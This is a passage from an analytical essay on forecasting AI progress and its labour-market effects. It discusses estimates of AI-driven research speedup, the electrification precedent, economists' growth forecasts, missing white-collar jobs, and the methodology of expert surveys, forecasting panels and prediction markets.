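Cotra argues that capability grows through both training compute and software, so if only software has accelerated, it must have sped up more than twofold for capability to grow twice as fast. Suppose compute normally grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency 10-fold. Software progress would then have to go about 2.6 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Better software depends in turn on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers' work is the square of the speedup in software progress,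 or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speedup in researchers' work must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at a speedup of about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

If researchers' speed keeps rising as AI improves, each round of progress comes sooner than the last, and an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year. She says the real speedup could be substantially more or less than tenfold. Much of the uncertainty comes from the squaring step, which assumes that researchers' work counts for half of software progress. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 3 to 5 if their work counts for two-thirds, and 8 to 27 if it counts for a third.

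A tenfold speedup of researchers would also not settle whether the loop sustains itself. If their work counts for half, total research effort has risen by √10, or about 3.2 times. Spread evenly over 16 ECI points, that is about 7.5% per point, half of what Cunningham and colleagues require. If most of the gain came in the last eight points, it is about 15% per point, which roughly meets their threshold. The public evidence doesn't show whether the gain was even or came mostly in those last points.

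Naam looked at the same model in September and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the other inputs unchanged, that would mean AI had raised total research effort only 1.3 to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. That range is hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate, and later evidence has gone against his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. He did acknowledge that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

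Naam also makes arguments that don't depend on that number. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra accepts much the same mechanism, since in her account AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace. They disagree about whether that help will grow faster than the research gets harder. Assuming either answer in a forecast to 2031 would be a mistake.

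### The 2025 pilot on acceleration

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%.

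The two groups' forecasts moved closer when participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts then gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. So the superforecasters' doubts were largely about whether AI could do such research. High scores on day-long tasks would have changed few forecasts, because many participants expected them anyway. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, so AI may meet this condition within the period the question covers.

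METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't resolve the question because it covers one company and uses a different measure and a later baseline. Progress would have to average three times its old pace over two years starting no later than January 2027, since the last period that would count is 2027–2028. The medians are only a rough guide to what forecasters believed, because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

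In the pilot, superforecasters and experts also disagreed about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The superforecasters gave each event a median chance below 0.5%, and the experts gave each more than 18%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI research would speed up threefold or even tenfold. Experts generally took the threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI at all, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit what even AGI could change.

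## Getting from capability to effects on jobs

A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do in 2031 can still be badly wrong about employment. Before a new capability changes the number of jobs, it has to become cheap and reliable, employers have to rearrange work around it, and customers have to decide how much more to buy at the lower price. The same capability can reduce or increase employment in an occupation, depending on how much more customers buy.

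### From a feasible task to a change in hiring

The first step toward effects on jobs is for an AI system to be able to do a task at all. METR's 50% time horizon measures roughly this, since it allows the AI to fail half the time. Employers also need the system to be reliable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote talk, gives the example of an AI agent with 70% accuracy. If the agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can hand over those tasks, but if it may fail at any task three times in ten, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

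Next, employers have to reorganise. Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI cut coding time to zero and nothing else changed, the same engineers would produce 1.5 times as much. To gain more, a company has to change how it does the other two-thirds, and that takes longer than buying an AI tool.

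Hiring usually changes first in the labour market, because it is easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. Wages and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) tend to change later. Someone who can't find office work may accept a worse-paid job, keep looking or give up. Only those who keep looking count as unemployed, so a forecast of unemployment can leave out much of the effect.

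### How automating most of a job can add workers

Suppose 100 people draft 1,000 contracts a week. Each contract takes four hours at $50 an hour and sells at cost, for $200. AI then does three of the four hours of work for $5 per contract, but somebody has to spend half an hour checking the result. A contract now needs 1.5 hours of human work and sells for $80. If a better AI cuts the human work to 12 minutes, the contract sells for $15.

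The number of drafters then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which describes how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is e and the new price is p, customers buy (200/p)^e times as many contracts as before.

| Elasticity of demand | Drafters needed, 1.5 hours of work left | Drafters needed, 12 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | 38 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 18 |
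| 1 (total spending stays the same) | 94 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 243 |

In the bottom right corner, AI has automated 95% of the work, and employment has more than doubled only because customers buy 49 times as many contracts. Demand for most things stops growing well before that. If AI did the last 12 minutes too, there would be no drafters, however many contracts people bought. Much of the disagreement about jobs is therefore about whether some human work will always remain.

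The tasks people still do also affect pay. If the final 12-minute check requires an experienced lawyer, lawyers' wages may rise, but if almost anyone can do it, wages may fall even as the number of drafters grows.

Narayanan gives examples of jobs that survived automation. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and translator employment has stayed roughly stable. These cases show that good AI need not reduce employment, but Narayanan chose occupations that survived, and their survival may be temporary. DiMarzio's *Introducing: BGInsights* reports that banks are now replacing tellers with staff in hybrid roles that demand more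 advanced skills.

Published projections depend on the same assumptions. In scenarios from the Hiring Lab of the jobs site Indeed, described in HR Dive, AI may make people more productive in their present roles, replace some of their tasks or create new ones. If replacement dominates, unemployment could reach 21.2% in the information sector and 11.8% in finance by 2032. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6 to 16 million American workers may have to change occupation, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. They also think the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces.

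### The electrification precedent

Those who expect slow effects argue mainly from history, and Narayanan and Kapoor's central precedent is electrification. Electric motors existed in the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work.

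Steam was also slow to raise productivity. Its effect in Britain became noticeable only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article published by the IMF (2025). The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and owners had to move workers into factories. Computers later required companies to reorganize their administration.

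Narayanan applies this history to AI in his keynote. AI changes the economy only when companies build products with it and people adapt their work to those products. The obstacles are unreliable output, old computer systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. A better model does not remove most of them, so Narayanan expects people to work through them gradually over a couple of decades, and he doubts that any single laboratory advance will suddenly change employment. He accepts one version of the claim that AGI is already here, because he thinks existing models could eventually transform the economy without further improvement.

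Early figures on use fit this account. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. The figures are out of date, and use at work has probably grown a good deal since, but a technology can be popular for some time before it affects much of the working day.

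Narayanan considers his framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The history of electricity therefore can't settle his dispute with people who expect an intelligence explosion, because they are predicting such a discontinuity.

But he doubts that such a loop would put everyone out of work. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees the others. An AI that improved itself might become faster and cheaper without becoming more creative, since a program can check speed but not creativity. A superintelligence that designed a cancer drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

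His prediction that people will keep the work nobody can specify depends partly on what they choose to let AI do. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says people are unlikely to leave such work to AI because of "unknown unknowns". He concedes that preventing irresponsible deployment will require policy and politics. If competition pushes companies to give AI this work too, his labour forecast could be wrong even if he is right about everything else.

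### Software that helps to install itself

The usual reply is that AI can spread much faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to buy machinery and rebuild, whereas an office worker can use a new AI model the day it is released, with their existing computer and internet connection. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are slow to change.

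Capable AI can also help organizations adopt it. Connecting a model to an old database is programming, and turning experienced employees' knowledge into written instructions is mostly interviewing and writing. If AI can do such work, a better model removes some of the obstacles on Narayanan's list. This is the strongest objection to his argument, because it means adoption depends partly on capability. A forecaster who expects AI to do nearly all desk work by 2031 should also expect it to do much of the work of installing it.

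This can happen quickly at AI companies. According to DoNews' *AI正在打断职场的“晋升天梯”* (2026), a Chinese article about AI and the career ladder, Anthropic reported in October that its staff's interactive AI agents had run for six times as many hours as the staff had worked. Junior employees' share of its technical staff had fallen from 21% to 14%, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9% within a year. But Anthropic's employees know AI unusually well and have early access to its models, so an insurance company or a hospital will probably change more slowly. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, describes AI adoption by American firms as faster than before but uneven.

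AI can also do little to shorten some delays. Some clinical trials have to follow patients for years, and regulators and courts may require a human to take responsibility even where AI makes fewer mistakes. Adoption is therefore likely to be fastest where work is digital, mistakes do little harm and the law doesn't require a human.

The assumed speed of adoption makes a large difference over five years. Suppose employers have so far given AI 10% of the work it can do well, and that adoption follows a standard S-curve. If going from 10% to 90% takes 20 years, they will have handed over 25% by 2031 and 50% by 2036. If it takes seven years, the figures are 72% and 98%. Two people with identical capability forecasts could therefore differ almost threefold on how much of that work AI will be doing in 2031.

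### Economists expect better AI and modest change

The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the most detailed survey on this question. From October 2025 to February 2026, the survey collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the American economy, first allowing for all their uncertainty and then assuming each scenario in turn.

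In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent, and robots can assist in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, though people can reasonably dispute the boundaries between them.

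| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, given rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, given rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives an overall forecast that labour force participation will fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58% in 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast was 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest is presumably due to an ageing population. They forecast unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. According to Fortune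 (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since retreated from their predictions.

The survey counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as inexpensively and reliably as people, so doubts about cost or reliability don't explain the economists' modest forecasts. The survey made no assumption about adoption, and many economists expected it to be slow. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which spread several decades before productivity rose as a result. Some thought that human work would remain a bottleneck in many industries, or that power stations and data centres would take too long to build. Others expected an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars to offset part of the benefit. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% a year.

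The economist Tyler Cowen reasons similarly. In a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicts that AI will radically change jobs and status without causing mass unemployment, and that human bottlenecks will limit growth to about 2.5%, up from 2%.

These reasons explain a delay to 2030 better than the forecast for 2050. The survey team calculated that annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. AI could achieve that by saving a fifth of the labour and other inputs behind present output, even if it contributed nothing to science. That seems a small effect for a technology that could already outdo every paralegal, clerk and software engineer two decades earlier, at no greater cost. The economists may be right that regulation and human bottlenecks would hold it back for that long, but past machines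 took over only part of human work, so they are weak evidence about machines that could take over most of it. The economists' median 80% range was also wide, from 1 to 7% growth a year.

AI experts differed from economists mainly about what rapid progress would do. The two groups gave almost the same probability, 62% and 61%, to moderate or rapid progress, and the same overall growth forecast for the years to 2029. But if progress is rapid, the AI experts' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 5.3%. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5%. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 often expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs, which would raise productivity even in work that AI doesn't do itself. Experts within each group disagreed with one another more than the two groups differed.

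Published economic models vary even more. The working paper cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it affects have low value or are hard to automate reliably. It also cites Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Acemoglu and Korinek largely describe different kinds of AI, so each could be right about the case he considers.

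The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 121 were in the final sample, and just two of those were from the group of very well-known economists the survey was meant to include. It also closed before most of this year's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development appeared. But a higher probability of rapid progress would not change the economists' growth forecast much. If their medians are treated as averages, raising that probability from 14% to 50% moves expected growth in the late 2040s from 2.5% to about 2.9%. For a much higher forecast, they would also have to expect rapid AI progress to have a larger effect on growth.

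### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

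Such a fall is unusual, because finance, information and professional services normally add jobs outside recessions, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in these industries has kept growing, so weak demand doesn't easily explain the decline. One would expect more output from fewer people if AI were replacing work.

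The timing fits AI less well. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4, with a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Very few employers could have replaced office staff with it. The report says higher interest rates and the end of huge pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed. Both are better explanations for the start of the decline, though AI could still have prolonged it.

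The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Axios reports that these industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. If that pace from April 2023 to autumn 2026 is the baseline, the shortfall is about 2.7 million jobs, rather than the 1.5 million estimated from the 2005 to 2019 path. The larger estimate starts from a peak that pandemic hiring had inflated, while the smaller one relies on a period that includes a severe recession. Neither estimate shows how many people employers would have hired without AI.

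Data on young workers point more directly to AI, but they conflict. The working paper cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that had adopted generative AI, where it should have been stronger if AI were the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that hiring has slowed for young people generally, including those outside AI-exposed industries.

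The Burning Glass report adds that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. The difference suggests a real effect, though not a large one. If the average share had been 20%, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4%.

Employers may also cut hiring before AI can do the work. S&P Global (2025) quotes one analyst who thinks AI is not yet replacing many jobs, but that companies' spending on AI in the hope of replacing workers may be displacing hiring. In that case AI would have reduced hiring without automating the missing jobs, and those jobs might return if the technology disappointed. Companies' own explanations are of little help in identifying AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan reports that whenever he and his colleagues examined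 software layoffs that a company had attributed to AI, the company was under financial pressure and had a reason to prefer that explanation.

Productivity figures are inconclusive. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues that office industries are driving a surge in American productivity. Economists at the bank RBC thought it too early to say that AI had caused a structural break. Productivity had grown at an annual rate of only 0.8% in the quarter they examined, while the spread of computers and the internet had brought growth above 3%. Quarterly figures are volatile, and even a real surge could have causes other than AI.

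The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is so far small relative to the whole labour market, whatever caused it. One percentage point of labour force participation is 2.76 million people, by the survey team's figures. If AI had caused the entire shortfall, and all of those people had stopped looking for work, participation would be about half a point lower. In the economists' rapid scenario, it falls by 3.5 points by 2030. AI will become a more convincing explanation if the shortfall keeps growing after interest rates fall, and if it appears in each occupation soon after AI can do that occupation's work.

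## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and crowds

Forecasts based on trend lines, compute projections or labour statistics also require judgements, such as whether a trend will last or how fast employers will change. Surveys and forecasting sites collect these judgements directly. Their organisers decide whom to ask, how to describe the event, whether people answer with a date or a probability, and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can move the resulting date by a decade or more, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

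### Who answers the largest survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. After a pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations, the team offered every participant $50, regardless of their forecasts' accuracy.

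A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and another large survey of AI researchers got 4%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. To reduce that risk, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and looked up details of many people who had not replied.

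Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part in the survey as the average invitee. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) 11 years earlier than other respondents. But even if half of all invitees had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast only about a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues also worry that AI researchers as a group may be too optimistic about their own field. A higher response rate wouldn't help with that, because the survey invites only AI researchers.

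### Asking for a date or for a probability

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents one of two forms of its HLMI question. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion should produce the same probability curve either way. Yet Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, although the fixed-probabilities form alone gives about 2040 and the fixed-years form about 2057.

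Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts. The numbers in it may act as hints. A person who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may take these for sensible dates and spread the probability across them, while a person who reads "10%" has to name an early year to match it. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked only for the years that matched 10%, 50% and 90%. Its dates would probably have been later if it had also asked for the probabilities that matched given years.

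A question's format may matter even more for small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times smaller than answers to the ordinary question. Only one study seems to have found such a large effect, but it is a good reason to try a second format before relying on anyone's estimate of an unlikely AI outcome.

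A forecaster interested in the next ten years can skip much of the later processing and look at the raw fixed-years answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives these for HLMI and for full automation of labour, which concerns occupations rather than tasks.

| Probability given in October 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
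| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 35% | 75% |
| Full automation of labour within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 12% | 30% |

AI researchers' forecast for 2033 can therefore be 0%, 6%, 10% or 18%, depending on the question and the type of average. The researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from those of a typical AI researcher, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

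### HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116

ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion, so most of the 13-year shift probably reflects a real change in opinion. The shift was also surprisingly large, given that the expected dates for 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

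AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again. But the answers are already an outdated guide to what researchers think now, because respondents gave them before almost all the evidence of 2025 and 2026, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up.

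In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. The gap is hard to explain, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the two dates.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference. One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruptions to science, but the survey data count against this being the whole explanation. By the averages in the table, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and full automation a 12% chance. If disruption alone explained the difference, they would have to think that a disruption serious enough to prevent automation was about 65% likely within 20 years, which very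 few AI researchers can have believed.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a hard case is likely to give a late date. They most often named computer and mathematical work, which includes the programming that AI now does for much of the industry. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or answered about adoption although both questions told them not to. AI Impacts could test whether question order matters by asking some people about difficult occupations before asking them about HLMI.

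Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation.

### Turning three answers into a curve

A typical respondent might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The ESPAI team fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. For each future year, it then averages the probabilities from everyone's curves. It publishes the year in which this average reaches 50%.

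A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One person thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors arise because the fitting method minimises squared differences in probability, so a miss of five percentage points near 99% counts no more than the same miss near 50%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. He replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

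The choice of average matters much more. Averaging people's dates doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for when the chance of full automation would reach 50% was 784,000 years. The alternatives are to take the mean or the median of people's probabilities for each year. Suppose five people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100, the same people say 5%, 40%, 95%, 99% and 100%, which gives a mean of 68% and a median of 95%. The median starts lower and finishes higher, so it gives a narrower range of dates and makes the group look surer than the mean does.

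Adamczewski found that many people put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while many others put it near 100%. The mean falls between the two groups, at a probability that few people gave.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 (published as 2116) | 2843 |
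| Both questions together, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row is Adamczewski's preferred version, which treats the two questions as different wordings of one. Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 probably comes from including the answers about full automation, since the median raw answers for HLMI alone put the 50% point 20 or 40 years away. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that any summary should show the range of opinion. In his version, the middle half of experts put the chance of the event happening by 2048 at between 1% and 60%.

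The table also helps to explain why the forecast date for full automation could move 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The curve for full automation takes more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%. When a curve is that flat, a change of a few percentage points in people's estimates moves the date by decades. Comparing two surveys by their probabilities for one fixed year, such as 2035, is safer than comparing the years in which they reach 50%.

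### A panel that answers every month

ESPAI recruits a new sample each time, so its results can change just because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP avoids this by surveying the same panel every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's average barely changed. But about 15% of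 participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The 2026 wave also produced LEAP's median AGI date of 2050, which does not fit well with the experts' forecasts of AI's effect on society. The median expert's numbers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but on average the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, an effect at least comparable to that of agriculture. Part of the difference arises because the first figure comes from medians and the second is a mean, which a minority with high expectations can pull up. The rest implies that some experts expect AI to change society as much as farming did without first matching skilled professionals at nearly all desk work. That is a possible but strange expectation, and they may not have compared their two answers.

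Experts' answers to LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon show a similar tension. When the survey opened, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. Yet the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so that date implies a doubling about every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters, usually the more sceptical group, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

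The experts may have expected progress to slow that much after December, or doubted that METR would still be measuring. It is at least as likely that people extend a trend when asked for a level at a near date, but rely on a general feeling about AI when asked what year a level will be reached. Anyone eliciting a forecast can detect this by asking both questions and showing people what their answers together imply.

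Questions with near deadlines also let organisers check forecasts soon after they are made. A forecast for December can be checked within months, but nobody can reward a forecast about 2100 for its accuracy within a useful time, so organisers have to trust that people have thought about it. In this survey, METR released a new measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and the panel's year-end figures already looked low.

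### Shares of a panel reported as probabilities

The LEAP question that titotal criticised asked what share of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. These can differ widely. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects colleagues to disagree over the descriptions, might answer that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that the whole panel will choose "rapid".

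The wording also makes people's views look more alike than they are. Suppose everyone expects 70% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% to choose it if not. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance should then answer 13%, and someone who gives it a 60% chance should answer 46%, so a 55-point disagreement shows up as 33 points. For measuring how much experts disagree, this is a bigger problem than an error in the average, which may be small.

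The institute had asked about a vote so that it could score the forecasts, and it has since corrected its text. Its 2026 question about AGI still relies on a vote but asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answers are at least probabilities of a definite event.

Critics also object that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In the economists' survey, even slow progress meant AI that could do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. People who expected AI to stall could reasonably choose "slow", because the question asked for the best match and no scenario described a stall. A reader who sees a large percentage for "slow" therefore can't tell how much of it reflects an expectation of stagnation, and many readers will assume that slow progress means little change from today. A fourth scenario with almost no progress would have solved this problem. The objection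 is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week.

### Metaculus and betting markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its figures change whenever people update their forecasts, so they reflect changes in opinion much faster than a survey does. In February 2026, its forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. By late 2026, that date had moved to April 2030.

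The Metaculus date alone doesn't show how much of this change came from people who changed their minds. Forecasters join and leave, and those who think AGI is far away have little reason to return to the question every month. LEAP records who answered each time, so its data can be used to separate changes of opinion from changes in the crowd.

ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus have all moved towards faster or larger effects since 2022. Forecasters who expect to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a long series of changes in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. Simply extending the trend would still be a mistake, because the ESPAI date had not changed in the six years before, and the three groups were responding to much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

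Prediction markets, where people bet money, work badly for distant dates. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AGI exists by the end of 2036, ten years away, and safe investments earn 4% a year. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% should value the contract at 34 cents today, and should value the opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not exist by then, at 34 cents too. The market prices of the two contracts add up to a dollar, so this trader has no reason to buy either one while the first is priced between 34 and 66 cents. The market price could therefore be wrong by 16 points in either direction, and a trader who bet against the error would expect to earn no more than from a safe investment.

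A market can shrink this range by paying interest on stakes, but interest does less to attract people who expect AGI to make everybody rich or to kill everybody, since they have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. Metaculus doesn't require people to stake money, so forecasting there doesn't tie up their savings, but they still wait years to find out whether they were right about AGI.

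### Who is missing

Each group leaves out people whose opinions might matter. ESPAI surveys researchers who have recently published papers, so it misses engineers who build the leading systems at AI companies but don't publish, as well as economists and managers who know how organisations adopt technology. Superforecasters have shown skill mainly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Metaculus attracts people who enjoy forecasting and are interested enough in AI to forecast it unpaid. Some of the most quoted figures also come from very few people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments, cites the 2025 pilot survey of 18 people on a threefold acceleration of AI progress.

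The most important people missing are probably company staff with private evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, people outside the companies will judge AI by systems that fall further and further behind the best ones.

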